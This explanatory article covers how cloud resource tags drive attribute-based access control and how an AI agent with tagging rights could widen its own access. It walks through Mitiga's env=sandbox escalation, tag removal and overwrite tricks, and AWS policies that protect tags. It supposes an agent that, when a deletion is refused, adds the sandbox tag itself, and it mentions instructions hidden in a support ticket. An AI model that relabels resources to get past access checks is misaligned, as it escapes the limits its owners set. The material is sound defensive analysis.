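# Integrity of the Tags and Labels That Decide What an AI Agent May Access

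## How can a tag decide what an AI agent may access?

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides who may do what in a computer system by comparing recorded facts, called attributes, with a rule, rather than by looking up a name on a list. An attribute might be the department a user works in, the time of day, or the project a file belongs to. On cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, many attributes are tags. A tag is a key-value pair, such as env=sandbox, that people or programs attach to virtual machines, databases and storage. Tags are often added first for bookkeeping. Once an access rule tests a tag's value, it is a governing tag, and anyone who edits it also changes who may do what.

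AI agents now work inside these systems. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as calling the cloud platform's interface to restart a server or delete a disk. The platform decides whether to allow an action by checking the identity the agent runs under against the rules, without assessing whether the action is sensible. Where those rules test tags, the decision depends on the tags.

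### The parts of a decision

The usual definition of attribute-based access control (ABAC) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method that grants or denies a request by applying policies to attributes of the subject, attributes of the object, and environment conditions. The subject is whoever makes the request, either a person or what NIST calls a non-person entity, such as an autonomous service. An AI agent is a non-person entity. The object is the resource requested. Environment conditions are facts that belong to neither the subject nor the object, such as the time or the current threat level.

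Cloud platforms call the identity that makes a request the principal and the object a resource. They call facts about the request itself, including the time and the action, request attributes. On AWS, a rule can test a resource tag, which the resource already has, or a request tag, which the caller is asking to write. The two are easy to confuse. One of Amazon's sample policies lets users start or stop a virtual machine only if its Owner tag equals their user name, so a user called richard needs a machine tagged Owner=richard.

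NIST also divides the access control system into parts. A policy decision point decides whether to allow an operation, and a policy enforcement point then allows or blocks it. A policy information point supplies the attribute values. The decision point uses whatever values it receives and has no independent way to check them.

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) defines a rule as a tuple ⟨SC, OC, EC, OP⟩, where SC, OC and EC are conditions on the subject, the object and the environment, and OP is the set of operations the rule covers. A request is a triplet ⟨u, o, op⟩, meaning that user u wants to perform operation op on object o. The system grants the request if at least one rule covers op and all of that rule's conditions are met. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

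### Why organizations adopt tags

The older and more familiar approach is role-based access control. An administrator defines a role such as "database operator", gives it permissions, and assigns people to it. Hu and colleagues treat this as more or less a special case of ABAC in which the role is the only attribute. Roles become awkward when access depends on several facts. If staff may open medical records only from certain locations and only after recent privacy training, a purely role-based system needs a separate role for each combination, a problem called role explosion.

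Role-based policies also become harder to maintain as resources are added. In an AWS example with three projects named Heart, Star and Lightning, each project has a policy that lists its resources, and somebody has to edit the list when Star gets a new server. With ABAC, a single policy allows access wherever the access-project tag on the principal matches the one on the resource. When a developer on Heart creates a server and tags it access-project=Heart, everyone on Heart can start and stop it without anyone editing the policy.

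Conditions based on attributes can greatly reduce the number of role assignments a large system needs. Microsoft's *Scale the management of Azure role assignments by using conditions* describes a hypothetical company that stores its customers' data in 128 storage accounts with 2,000 containers each, one container per customer. Giving each customer access to its own container could take 256,000 role assignments, well beyond Azure's limit. Microsoft's solution instead uses conditions that test attributes of the customer's identity.

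Hu and colleagues point out that ABAC makes it hard to find out in advance who can reach a given object, since the owner may have to simulate the request for every known subject. ABAC also requires trusting more people. With an access list, the object's owner or an administrator enters the names, whereas an ABAC decision also depends on everyone who assigns attributes. The developer on Heart who typed a tag while creating a server was granting access to it, probably without thinking of it that way.

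### One request, step by step

A company might run a maintenance agent on Google Cloud that restarts hung virtual machines and deletes unused ones. Its owners want it to have full control in the sandbox, where nothing important runs, and none elsewhere. They put the agent's service account (an identity for software) into a group and grant that group the Compute Admin role on the condition `resource.matchTag('env', 'sandbox')`. The agent can then administer any virtual machine tagged `env=sandbox`. The cloud security company Mitiga used the same conditional grant in a May 2025 demonstration.

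The grant combines a role with an attribute. In *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, deGraaf (2023) expects most deployments to mix the two.

When the agent tries to delete a machine called build-7, its software sends a request with the service account's credentials. The platform confirms the account's identity, finds the grants that apply to it, and checks the condition by looking up the tags on build-7. It allows the deletion if env=sandbox is among them. The facts used in this decision come from several places, and different people can write them.

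| What the platform reads | Where it reads it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal: the agent's service account | The credentials sent with the request | Administrators of service accounts |
| Membership of the group | The company's directory | Administrators of the group |
| The operation and its target: delete build-7 | The request | The agent |
| The rule and its condition | The project's access policy | Administrators of access policies |
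| The tag env=sandbox | The machine, or the project, folder or organization above it | Anyone with the right to attach that tag there |

The bottom row is the weak one. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags* separates the Tag Administrator, who creates the `env` key and the values it may take, from the Tag User, who attaches an existing value to a resource or removes it. A Tag User needs that role on both the tag value and the resource. In this example, someone with that access can change which machines the agent can delete.

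Nor does the tag have to sit on build-7 itself. According to Google Cloud's *Tags overview*, a resource inherits the tags of its project, folder and organization unless it has its own value for the same key. The value that decides the request may therefore date from before build-7 existed. (Google Cloud also has simpler annotations that it calls labels, which have nothing to do with confidentiality. Its allow and deny policies cannot test them, so an agent that edits only those does not change the outcome of this rule.)

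The platform never checks what build-7 is used for. If the tag is wrong, the request goes through the same steps, and the wrong answer looks the same as a correct one.

### An unchanged policy can give a changed answer

Google Cloud illustrates this with a group of developers who may manage only machines tagged env: dev. Without anyone editing the access policy, the developers gain control of a machine when someone attaches that tag, and lose control when the company promotes the machine to production and someone replaces the tag with env: prod.

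This is how ABAC is meant to work. Hu and colleagues list it among the advantages that changing an attribute value is enough to change a decision. But it means that two different things need protecting:

- **Policy integrity**: only authorized people have changed the rules, and the rules still express what their authors intended.
- **Attribute integrity**: the values that the rules test are correct and current, and only those entitled to write them have done so.

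An organization's access policy can stay the same while the tags it relies on change. If forty production machines acquire the tag env=sandbox during a month, an auditor who compares this month's policy with last month's, line by line, will find no difference.

Five years later, Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) argued in NIST's *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that confidence in any access decision depends on the accuracy, integrity and timely availability of attributes. A wrong value has the same effect on the decision whether it came from complacency, error, delay or malice. Both NIST documents require that a subject not be able to modify an object's attributes to manipulate the decision, just as employees should not be able to alter their own security clearance. The later document also grades sources of attributes by how trustworthy they are, and puts self-reported values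 in the lowest grade. A tag that an agent sets on a machine it then tries to administer looks very much like a self-reported value.

Any attribute that a rule tests is part of the access control, whether it is a tag or a file name that few people think of as a security setting. Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage* warns that anyone who restricts access by attributes must also protect those attributes, and its first example is a file path. If a rule allows access to files under a certain path, a principal that can rename files can get around the rule.

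A tag's meaning can change while the rule that refers to it stays the same. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* describes a company that deletes a tag value and later creates another with the same name for a different purpose. A condition that refers to the name then applies to the new value, and principals may get access that nobody intended. Conditions that refer to permanent identifiers, which Google Cloud never reuses, reduce this risk, but someone has to update the policies whenever the company deletes and recreates a tag.

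### What is different about agents

All of this has long applied to human staff and ordinary scripts too. Agents make it more pressing, partly because they choose their actions at run time. A reviewer can read a maintenance script and see that it never changes a tag, but nobody can check an agent's future actions that way. In an April 2026 blog post on agents' access to its resources, AWS concludes that designers must assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The maintenance agent's permission to attach tags therefore matters even if the agent has never used it, because on Google Cloud the agent could gain access to a production machine by attaching env=sandbox to it.

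The same post also notes that agents work at machine speed, so the effects of a misconfigured permission multiply quickly. Google Cloud says a tag change usually takes effect within two minutes but can take up to about seven. Even if someone notices the wrong tag on build-7 and removes it at once, the agent may still have several minutes to act on the old value.

Maintaining tags is the kind of repetitive work that organizations like to automate, so an agent may do the tagging itself. Infracost's *Tag Compliance*, from a company that sells cloud cost tools, describes an agent that looks for missing or invalid tags every day, tries to work out the right value, and proposes a fix. Such an agent needs permission to write tags only if it also applies the fixes. The permissions that AWS lists for tag-compliance work include adding, updating and removing tags. Agents that create machines can also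 end up with permission to change existing tags. deGraaf notes that on AWS, setting a tag while creating a resource requires the same permission as setting one later, which makes it easy to grant too much by accident.

It is less clear how often agents hold such rights. Mitiga found dozens of public configuration templates that give the Tag User role to application teams or to the service accounts of automated build systems, and reports that many organizations do not treat tagging permissions as sensitive. This evidence is about conventional automation, not agents, though agents that take over the same tasks seem likely to inherit the same permissions.

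Providers are extending conditional grants to the agents' own tools. Many agents reach cloud services through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol and makes calls on its behalf. Yankulin, in *Generosity Under Conditions*, explains that Google Cloud's standard role for using these servers gives access to every one available in a project, and shows how a condition can limit the role to two named tools of the BigQuery database service. The condition tests the tool's name. An agent can choose which tool to call but cannot change the tool's name, as it might change a tag. AWS has added context keys, which are facts about a request that a rule can test, so that customers can apply different rules when an agent rather than a developer makes a call.

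Such conditions can limit which tools the maintenance agent uses, but which machines it can access still depends on the env=sandbox tag, which can fail in three ways. Someone, possibly the agent itself, can rewrite the tag. It can also go out of date (tag drift), for example if a team starts serving customers from build-7 without changing the tag. Or the platform may never read it. Azure storage, for example, does not apply the conditions on role assignments when a caller uses a shared key.

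## Can an agent widen its own access by changing a tag?

An agent can widen its own access by changing a tag if it already has a grant that depends on that tag and is allowed to attach it. Mitiga demonstrated this on Google Cloud in 2025 with an account that seemed to have only two modest roles. Viewer let it read the project's settings, and Tag User let it attach existing tags. The account also belonged to a group whose members could administer any virtual machine tagged env=sandbox. Mitiga's researcher, acting as an attacker, attached that tag to a machine outside the sandbox and then removed the machine's public IP address, a change the Viewer role does not permit.

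The same method would have worked on every virtual machine in the environment, and an attacker could have deleted the machines or changed their configuration. Nobody had edited the access policy or given the account another role. Mitiga lists four preconditions:

1. The account has the Viewer and Tag User roles.
2. An access policy grants some role on the condition that the resource has a particular tag.
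3. The tag's key and value already exist, since a Tag User cannot create them.
4. The conditional grant covers the account, either by name or through a group.

The maintenance agent already meets the last three because its owners put it in the group so that it could work in the sandbox. It needs only the right to attach the tag. The demonstration used the Viewer role to find the condition and the matching tag, but an agent whose instructions already mention env=sandbox might not need that role.

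A reviewer could easily miss this because Google Cloud's console listed only the two modest roles for Mitiga's account. The administrator role appeared in the project's access policy, under the group's name.

The new access did not include permission to request credentials for the machine's service account directly, because Google Cloud separates that permission from control of the machine. But an administrator can log in to the machine and obtain the credentials there, so how much further an attacker gets depends on what the account may do. It also depends on the role in the conditional grant. Mitiga used Compute Admin, but a company can attach the same kind of condition to a role over databases or any other service that supports tags.

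Mitiga attributes this problem to misconfiguration by customers and does not consider it a vulnerability in Google Cloud. That seems fair, since the platform applied every rule as written. But the mistake is easy to make, because one administrator can write a sensible conditional grant while another assigns the Tag User role for a reporting task, and neither action looks dangerous.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern semantic privilege escalation. An agent makes a series of authorized calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorize. Access control that checks one call at a time cannot detect this. The platform checks whether the agent may attach tags when it attaches the tag, and later checks whether the machine has the tag when the agent deletes the machine.

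### Adding, removing and changing tags

Mitiga's researcher added a tag that an allow rule required. On AWS, an agent under Amazon's sample Owner policy could do the same by writing its own name in a machine's Owner tag, which would let it start and stop that machine. Island's *The True Power of AWS Tags* (2022), an engineering post from a software company, gives a similar example with databases. Members of the infra team may read tables tagged `owner: infra`, so a member who can also tag other teams' tables can read those too, an escalation Island calls "pretty easy".

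AWS lets customers limit which tags a caller may write. One of AWS's sample policies allows users to tag virtual machines only with the key `environment` and the values `preprod` or `production`. An agent under this policy could not write `environment=sandbox`. It could still change a machine's tag from `production` to `preprod`, because the policy checks only the new value.

AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags* describes a policy that lets users terminate virtual machines, except those tagged environment=production. Under this deny rule, an agent gains access to a production machine by removing or overwriting its tag. The rule fails open, meaning it does not protect a machine that has no environment tag, whereas an allow rule that requires a tag fails closed and gives no access when the tag is missing.

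*AWS Resource Provisioning with Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC)* (2021), from the security company Tenable, shows that removing a tag and overwriting it need to be prevented separately. In its example, a user may create new roles only with the tag resourceGroup=groupA, so that other policies can restrict what those roles do. A user who later removed the tag or replaced groupA with another value would escape the restrictions. AWS has one permission for removing a role's tags and another for writing them, so a user denied only the first could still overwrite the tag.

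Google Cloud can also deny permissions based on tags. If a machine inherits env=prod from its folder, an agent can get around a deny rule for that tag without removing the folder's tag. It can attach a different env value to the machine itself, which overrides the inherited one.

On AWS, an agent that is allowed to add a tag but not to edit the existing one could still make the result of an access rule unpredictable. AWS warns that some services let the same machine have both stack=production and Stack=test. Access conditions ignore capitalization in tag keys, and a condition will match only one of the two tags.

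An agent can also gain access by changing a tag on its own identity. AWS's *Using tags in IAM permission policies* includes a policy that lets a caller stop a virtual machine only if the caller's project tag matches the machine's. If an agent on the Heart project can change its own tag to Star, it can stop every Star machine after a single edit. The machines' tags don't change, so someone who monitors only those would miss the edit. The agent loses access to Heart's machines until it changes its tag back.

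In Mitiga's Google Cloud setup, the condition checked the machine's tag, and group membership determined who got the role. The closest equivalent there to editing one's own tag would be adding oneself to the group.

### Effective reach

A list of the machines an agent can access today leaves out those it could access after changing some tags. For a conditional grant, let D be the resources that already have the required tag. Let W be the resources that the grant covers and whose governing tag the agent can set to the required value. The agent's effective reach is the union of the two, D ∪ W.

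Suppose a company has 200 virtual machines on Google Cloud and grants the maintenance agent control of any that are tagged env=sandbox. Twelve machines have the tag, and all twelve are in a folder that contains 30 machines. (A folder on Google Cloud is a group of projects.) The agent's effective reach depends on where it can attach the tag:

| Where the agent can attach env=sandbox | Machines in D | Machines in W | Effective reach |
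|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The folder that contains the sandbox | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| A different folder of 30 machines | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| The whole organization | 12 | 200 | 200 |

If the agent can change tags across the whole organization, the condition no longer limits it. The access policy still appears to confine the agent to the sandbox, but it can reach 200 machines, 188 of them outside the sandbox. If the agent can change tags only in the sandbox's own folder, it can reach 30 machines rather than 42, because the folder's 30 machines already include the 12 in the sandbox.

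The agent may not need to tag the machines one by one, because machines inherit tags from their folder. A single env=sandbox tag on the folder would cover every machine in it that has no env value of its own. An agent that is allowed to attach cost-center tags everywhere but not to use env=sandbox adds nothing to W. AWS therefore recommends letting only authorized users change tags used for access decisions.

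The same calculation works for a deny rule. D is then the set of resources the rule leaves open, and W is the set from which the agent can remove the protective tag. If 50 of the 200 machines are tagged environment=production and the agent may terminate all the others, D contains 150. If the agent can also remove or overwrite the tag on any machine, its effective reach is all 200.

When the agent can change its own project tag, W contains the machines of every project whose tag value it can give itself. The tag has only one value at a time, so the agent can never access all of these machines at once. Effective reach still includes them all, because an agent that deletes Heart's machines and then Star's has done as much damage as one that deletes both after having access to both from the start.

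A cruder method is to assume that conditions give no protection. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a tool that does this for types of condition it does not recognize, treating them as met in allow rules and unmet in deny rules. If a tool treated the sandbox condition this way, it would report that the agent could reach all 200 machines, whether or not the agent could change any tags. This overestimate is safe, but it does not show whether a tag is well protected.

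### New access can bring new tagging rights

D ∪ W may need to be calculated more than once, because a machine that the agent gains can give it further rights to change tags. Suppose the agent can attach env=sandbox only within a folder of 30 machines, where it starts with access to 12 and can gain the other 18. One of those 18 is a build server whose service account has the Tag User role over the whole organization, much like those Mitiga found in public configuration templates. As administrator of that server, the agent can log in and use the service account's credentials to tag the remaining 170 machines, which gives it access to all 200.

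The calculation therefore has to be repeated until it adds nothing new. Let R₀ = D, and let

Rₙ₊₁ = D ∪ W(Rₙ),

where W(Rₙ) contains the resources that the agent could relabel with all the rights it would have if it controlled everything in Rₙ. In the example, R₀ contains 12 machines, R₁ contains 30, and R₂ contains 200. R₃ is the same as R₂, so the calculation stops. It always stops eventually, because every round except the last adds at least one machine and the number of machines is finite.

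Software that looks for privilege escalation on AWS already uses this kind of repetition. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates for passing permissions from one type of entity to another. Their tool follows existing connections between users, groups, roles and services until no entity gains another permission. It then considers which new connections a compromised identity could open with the permissions it holds, and starts again. The researchers also obtained two real configurations from a cloud security startup. Both contained at least one escalation path of five or more steps, which a check that looked only one step ahead would have missed.

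Hu, Wang and colleagues identify five mechanisms an attacker can use: attaching a policy, having another service grant the permission, inheriting permissions from a group or role, running code as another identity, and taking over another identity's credentials. All five pass permissions between identities. Relabeling is not among them. When an agent tags a production machine env=sandbox, no permission passes to another identity, but the agent's existing permission now covers one more machine. A tool that traces only how permissions move between identities could therefore miss the change, even if it repeats its calculation correctly.

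The calculation also has to include things the agent could create. In an example from Shevrin and Margalit, an administrator can manage any role whose name begins with dept2/, except its own. Only roles whose names begin with dept1/ may read a classified storage bucket. The administrator cannot change its own permissions, but it can create another dept2/ role and give that role control over storage. Acting as that role, it can then delete the policy that protects the bucket and read the contents. Role names act as attributes here, and the administrator chooses the new role's name.

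The simple formula assumes that the agent never has to give up any rights. This is true when the agent only adds sandbox tags, but not for every kind of relabeling. An agent that changes its project tag from Heart to Star loses any rights that depended on Heart. Shevrin and Margalit point out that an attacker on AWS may need to reduce its own permissions before gaining more. A complete check therefore has to examine the combinations of tags that the agent could produce and the order in which it could produce them. The number of combinations can become very large.

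### How hard is the question in general?

Computer scientists have studied the general version of this problem since the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represent a system as a table with a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not already contain it.

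For the maintenance agent, the right might be permission to delete a machine, and the cell would be in the agent's row and the column for build-7, a machine that now serves customers. Attaching a tag is one of the possible commands. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trustworthy subjects from the table before asking the question, because otherwise the answer is often a trivial yes: an honest administrator could always grant the right. Effective reach follows the same logic when it counts only the tag changes the agent can make.

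Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. They showed that commands in such a table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents a square of the tape, and the rights record the symbol on each square and the machine's position. One right appears only if the Turing machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine in general whether a Turing machine will reach that state, so none can determine in general whether the right will appear.

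A company may still be able to check its own cloud. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but Harrison and colleagues note that people can still settle individual cases or restricted classes. Their proof relies on an unlimited supply of new subjects to extend the tape. If commands cannot create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. Such a problem can be solved with memory that grows only moderately with its size, but every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

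Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. The first concerns systems in which every command performs a single operation, and they corrected the proof. The second concerns the step from the general question to the question about a right to one particular object, such as build-7. The narrower question is also undecidable, and the main theorem stands.

Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu (2013) later studied attributes instead of rights in *Reachability Analysis for Role-based Administration of Attributes*. They analyze rules of the form ⟨ar, c, val⟩, each of which lets administrators in the role ar give a user the value val if the user's current attributes satisfy the condition c. The reachability problem is to determine whether a series of permitted changes could give a user a particular combination of values.

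One of their examples shows how the order of changes can defeat a rule. A manager may give an officer top-secret clearance only if the officer already has secret clearance and does not work part time. The rule checks working hours only when the manager assigns the clearance, so a manager can give it to a full-time officer and then change the status of that officer, who keeps the clearance, to part time.

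Jin and colleagues prove that the reachability problem is decidable, since there are only finitely many combinations of values, but PSPACE-complete in general. It is much easier in some restricted cases:

- **Independent attributes with one value each.** If every change to an attribute depends only on that attribute's current value, the problem amounts to finding a path through a graph of values. An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
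- **Attributes with several values, and no rule that requires a value to be absent.** A list of skills is an example. This case is also solvable in polynomial time.
- **Attributes with one value each, and rules that connect them.** The problem is PSPACE-complete even if no rule requires a value to be absent, because the values may have to change many times before they all fit.

For the second case, their algorithm goes through the rules and adds every value it can. It repeats this until a round adds nothing, because a value added in one round may satisfy a condition in the next. This is the same idea as repeating the calculation of effective reach. In simulations with up to 30 attributes of 30 possible values each, the algorithm took no more than about 15 milliseconds.

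Google Cloud's Tag User role is close to the easiest case. A resource has one value for each key, and the role's right to attach a tag doesn't depend on the resource's other tags. Looking up the agent's rights is therefore mostly enough to tell whether it can change env to sandbox on build-7. AWS policies can make permission to write one tag depend on tags already present. Such conditions can protect tags, but they also bring the analysis closer to the hard case. The analysis may still be manageable in practice, since Shevrin and Margalit's tool took less than a minute to find attacks of up to five steps in accounts with hundreds of resources.

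Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy*, extend the problem to users who inherit attributes from groups. They show that it remains PSPACE-complete in general, though some restricted cases can be solved in polynomial time. In one of their examples, an administrator may give a user access to one room only if the user does not have access to another. The user can still end up with access to both if someone later gives a group the user inherits from access to the second room. Similarly, when a machine inherits tags from a folder, a change to the folder's tags may invalidate an earlier check on the machine's tags.

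These results do not fully cover an agent that gains tagging rights over time. Jin and colleagues assume that the administrators stay the same while users' attributes change, and they leave to future work the case in which administrators are ordinary users with attributes. They also caution that their model may not suit systems in which users modify the attributes of objects they created, as cloud users often do. A more general model that includes theirs would be at least as hard to analyze, and their fast algorithms might not work for it.

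### Has an AI agent done this outside a test?

None of the works cited here documents a case, outside a test, in which an AI agent widened its own access by changing a tag. Mitiga's demonstration shows that the method works, but a researcher carried it out, not an agent. The cited research on privilege escalation by agents consists of threat models and surveys rather than incident reports, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

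There is also little evidence about what might lead an agent to try it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when adversarial input prompts them to. An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in a support ticket that the maintenance agent reads. This assumption leaves out an agent that relabels a machine to finish its work. If the platform refused to let the agent delete a machine that appeared unused, the agent might look up the condition for deletion, conclude that someone had forgotten the sandbox tag, and add it. An agent whose job is to correct missing tags could make the same mistake without trying to delete anything.

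## How can the power to change tags be kept from the agent?

The basic safeguard is that no identity should both set a governing tag and benefit from it. The maintenance agent benefits from env=sandbox, so someone else should attach that tag. Google Cloud makes this fairly easy, because the company can deny the agent permission to attach env=sandbox and still let it attach other tags. On AWS, identities cannot create or modify tags by default, according to AWS's *Tag Editor identity-based policy examples*, so an agent can break the rule only if an administrator has granted it too many permissions.

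The rule also has to cover identities that work together. deGraaf describes an attacker who has compromised two principals, neither of which can do what the attacker wants on its own. If the first can move its project's resources to the second's project by changing a tag, the second gains access to them, even though neither has set a tag that benefits itself. A company with a tagging agent and a maintenance agent has the same problem if one malicious document could influence both, so it should treat the two as a single identity when applying the rule.

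The simplest way is to give the agent no tagging rights, if its job allows that. An agent that creates machines may have to tag them, and one that corrects cost-center tags has to edit those tags. For such agents, the platform has to allow some tag changes and refuse others.

### AWS's organization-wide policy

On AWS, a service control policy limits what identities in a company's accounts may do. It grants nothing, so an agent also needs an ordinary permission for each call. AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* gives an example that protects a tag called access-project. It has three kinds of statement:

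1. If a resource already has an access-project tag and its value differs from the caller's, the caller may not change any of the resource's tags.
2. A caller may not set access-project to any value except its own.
3. A caller without an access-project tag may not change any tags.

Every statement exempts a role called iam-admin. On EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, the statements cover both the call that writes tags and the one that deletes them.

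Suppose the company runs its maintenance agent on AWS, uses env in place of access-project, and gives the agent's role the tag env=sandbox. If the agent also has ordinary permission to tag everything, the policy has these effects:

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Change a production machine's env tag to sandbox | Refused by statement 1 |
| Change a production machine's cost-center tag | Refused by statement 1 |
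| Change a sandbox machine's env tag to production | Refused by statement 2 |
| Change its own role's env tag to production | Refused by statement 2 |
| Change a sandbox machine's cost-center tag | Allowed |
| Add env=sandbox to a machine that has no env tag | Allowed |

The last row breaks the separation rule. AWS allows this permission so that teams can tag new resources as their own, but it also lets the agent claim any machine that has no env tag. If 12 of the company's 200 machines have env=sandbox, 50 have env=production and the other 138 have no env tag, the agent can gain access to 150 machines. The company could tag every machine before it relies on the policy, or let only iam-admin set a machine's first env tag.

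The agent can also change every other tag on the sandbox machines, which matters if another rule tests one of them. For instance, if a rule forbids deleting machines tagged keep=true, the agent could remove that tag and then delete the machine. The company can protect a second tag in the same way, but AWS warns that this could double the length of the policy.

The policy may have another gap. AWS's stated aim is that only an IAM administrator can modify the tag once someone has set it. However, deGraaf notes that the condition on requested values applies to values a caller removes as well as those it assigns. So a request to delete env=sandbox from a sandbox machine, naming both the key and the value, seems to pass all three statements. The machine would then have no env tag, and a caller with env=production could claim it. A company that adopts the policy should test this case.

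Because the policy exempts iam-admin, the agent must have no way to act as that role. According to Towards the Cloud, service control policies also don't cover the organization's management account, principals from outside the organization, or service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. The policy would therefore not restrict an agent that runs in the management account.

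The protection also slows ordinary work. Only iam-admin can now promote a machine from sandbox to production by changing its tag, and every developer who tags anything needs an env tag too.

### Tags set at creation and tags changed later

A company can also put the restrictions in the agent's own permissions. deGraaf explains why such a permission has to check both the tag value already on the resource and the one the agent wants to write. If it checks only the existing value, the agent can give its own machines to another project. If it checks only the new value, the agent can take over other projects' machines by writing its own value on them. deGraaf found several sample policies in Amazon's documentation that left out the check on the existing value.

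One sample in AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon RDS resources during creation* appears to let a user change a production database's tag from prod to dev. Its tagging permission forbids only setting the tag to environment=prod, and it applies to existing databases as well as new ones.

EC2 has a condition that avoids this problem. A sample policy in AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation* lets users attach any tags to a machine while launching it but not to a machine that already exists. With this permission, the maintenance agent could launch a machine tagged env=sandbox and administer it, but could not change the tags on build-7. This still technically breaks the separation rule, but it is usually harmless because the agent gains control only of a machine it has just made. The risk is greater if the agent can launch the machine from a copy of a production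 disk or attach a powerful role to it, so the company has to restrict those rights separately.

The condition is also easy to get wrong. It lists the calls that count as creating something, which in EC2 include the tagging call itself. So deGraaf warns against wildcards that would match that call, because they would again let the agent tag existing machines.

The condition also does not make tags compulsory. EC2 checks the tagging permission only when a launch request includes tags, so an agent that sends none skips that check. The new machine has no env tag, so a deny rule for env=production does not apply to it, and under AWS's organization-wide policy, the first team to tag it can claim it. To require a tag, the company has to put a condition on the launch call, which AWS notes its organization-wide policy does not do.

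Tools for creating resources can require tags too. *Tag Policy Compliance* (Baker, 2026) describes how Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from configuration files, gained support in late 2025 for enforcing a company's tag policies on AWS. This helps with honest mistakes, but an agent that can call AWS directly can bypass Terraform.

### How much of AWS can such rules cover?

These controls work only where the service supports them. According to Tenable, a type of resource must accept tags at creation and let a rule check which tags the creation request contains. In 2020, the security researcher Scott Piper found that only about 43% of AWS's permissions for creating resources let a customer both tag the new resource and restrict the tags. ramimac.me's *The state of ABAC on AWS (in 2024)* (2024) repeated the count in February 2024 using the same method and got about 58%, although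 the number of permissions for creating resources had almost doubled.

Two important gaps remained in 2024: creating tables in the DynamoDB database service and creating storage buckets in S3. AWS has since added tag-based control to both, announcing support for DynamoDB tables in *Amazon DynamoDB announces general availability of attribute-based access control* (2024) and for ordinary S3 buckets in *Amazon S3 now supports attribute-based access control* (2025). Customers can now also require particular tags when someone creates a bucket, according to AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*. AWS is still expanding coverage, and in August 2026 it extended tag-based control to the streams that record changes to DynamoDB tables (*Amazon DynamoDB Streams now supports attribute-based access control*, 2026).

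AWS now marks roughly two-thirds of its services as fully supporting tag-based control, meaning that all three of the main tag conditions work for every type of resource. This figure counts services, so it isn't comparable with the 43% and 58%, which count permissions. It also overstates the gap, because some of the remaining services, such as the billing dashboards, have no individual resources for a rule to single out. But S3, the Lambda service for running code, AWS's identity service and Bedrock AgentCore, which customers use to run AI agents, have only partial support. Route 53, which directs internet traffic to a company's servers, has none.

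Support can also depend on a setting. AWS's *Enabling ABAC in general purpose buckets* explains that tag-based control is off by default for each S3 bucket, and that anyone with the s3:PutBucketAbac permission can turn it on or off. If a deny rule protects buckets tagged environment=production, an agent with that permission could presumably disable the protection without changing a tag. The separation rule should also cover this setting.

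AWS services that support tags use different calls to change them. EC2 uses CreateTags, the RDS database service uses AddTagsToResource, and the identity service uses TagRole for roles and TagUser for users. ramimac.me points out that AWS has no generic way to protect sensitive tags, so a company has to list the calls for each service, and any call it leaves out is not blocked. The list can also change. Once a company turns on tag-based control for an S3 bucket, the old calls for changing the bucket's tags stop working and callers have to use TagResource and UntagResource. A policy that blocks only the old calls would then no longer protect the bucket's tags.

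Listing all these calls takes up space in a policy. AWS's policy covers four services in 2,859 characters, and the limit was 5,120 when AWS published it. AWS estimated that 4 to 18 more services would fit. AWS (2026) has since doubled the limit to 10,240 characters and raised the number of policies that a customer can attach at one point in the organization from five to ten, which increases the total space there from 25,600 to 102,400 characters. AWS (2025) also allowed wildcards at the beginning or in the middle of a call's name, so one pattern can match several tagging calls and policies can be shorter. Space is now much less of a problem, but someone still has to find every call and test the policy.

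A complete policy can still fail if the platform does not apply it. One Cloud Please's *Security September* (2020) describes a flaw in CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from templates. A user could change an S3 bucket's tags through a template even if a policy explicitly denied them permission to tag it. AWS fixed the flaw after the author reported it, and two other services seem to have had similar ones. The maintenance agent could have used this route in 2020 if it had been able to run templates.

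### Reserving the attributes that matter

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across a group of machines (nodes), protects certain tags (labels) by name. An administrator can label some nodes as reserved for an application that handles personal data, and Kubernetes then runs the application only on nodes with that label. Before the fix, each node could write its own labels. *KEP-279*, the design document for the fix, describes an intruder who controls one node and gives it the label `foo/dedicated=customer-info-app`. Kubernetes then sends the application to the intruder's node, possibly along with the personal data. The same method could capture a public web server and the secret key for its certificate.

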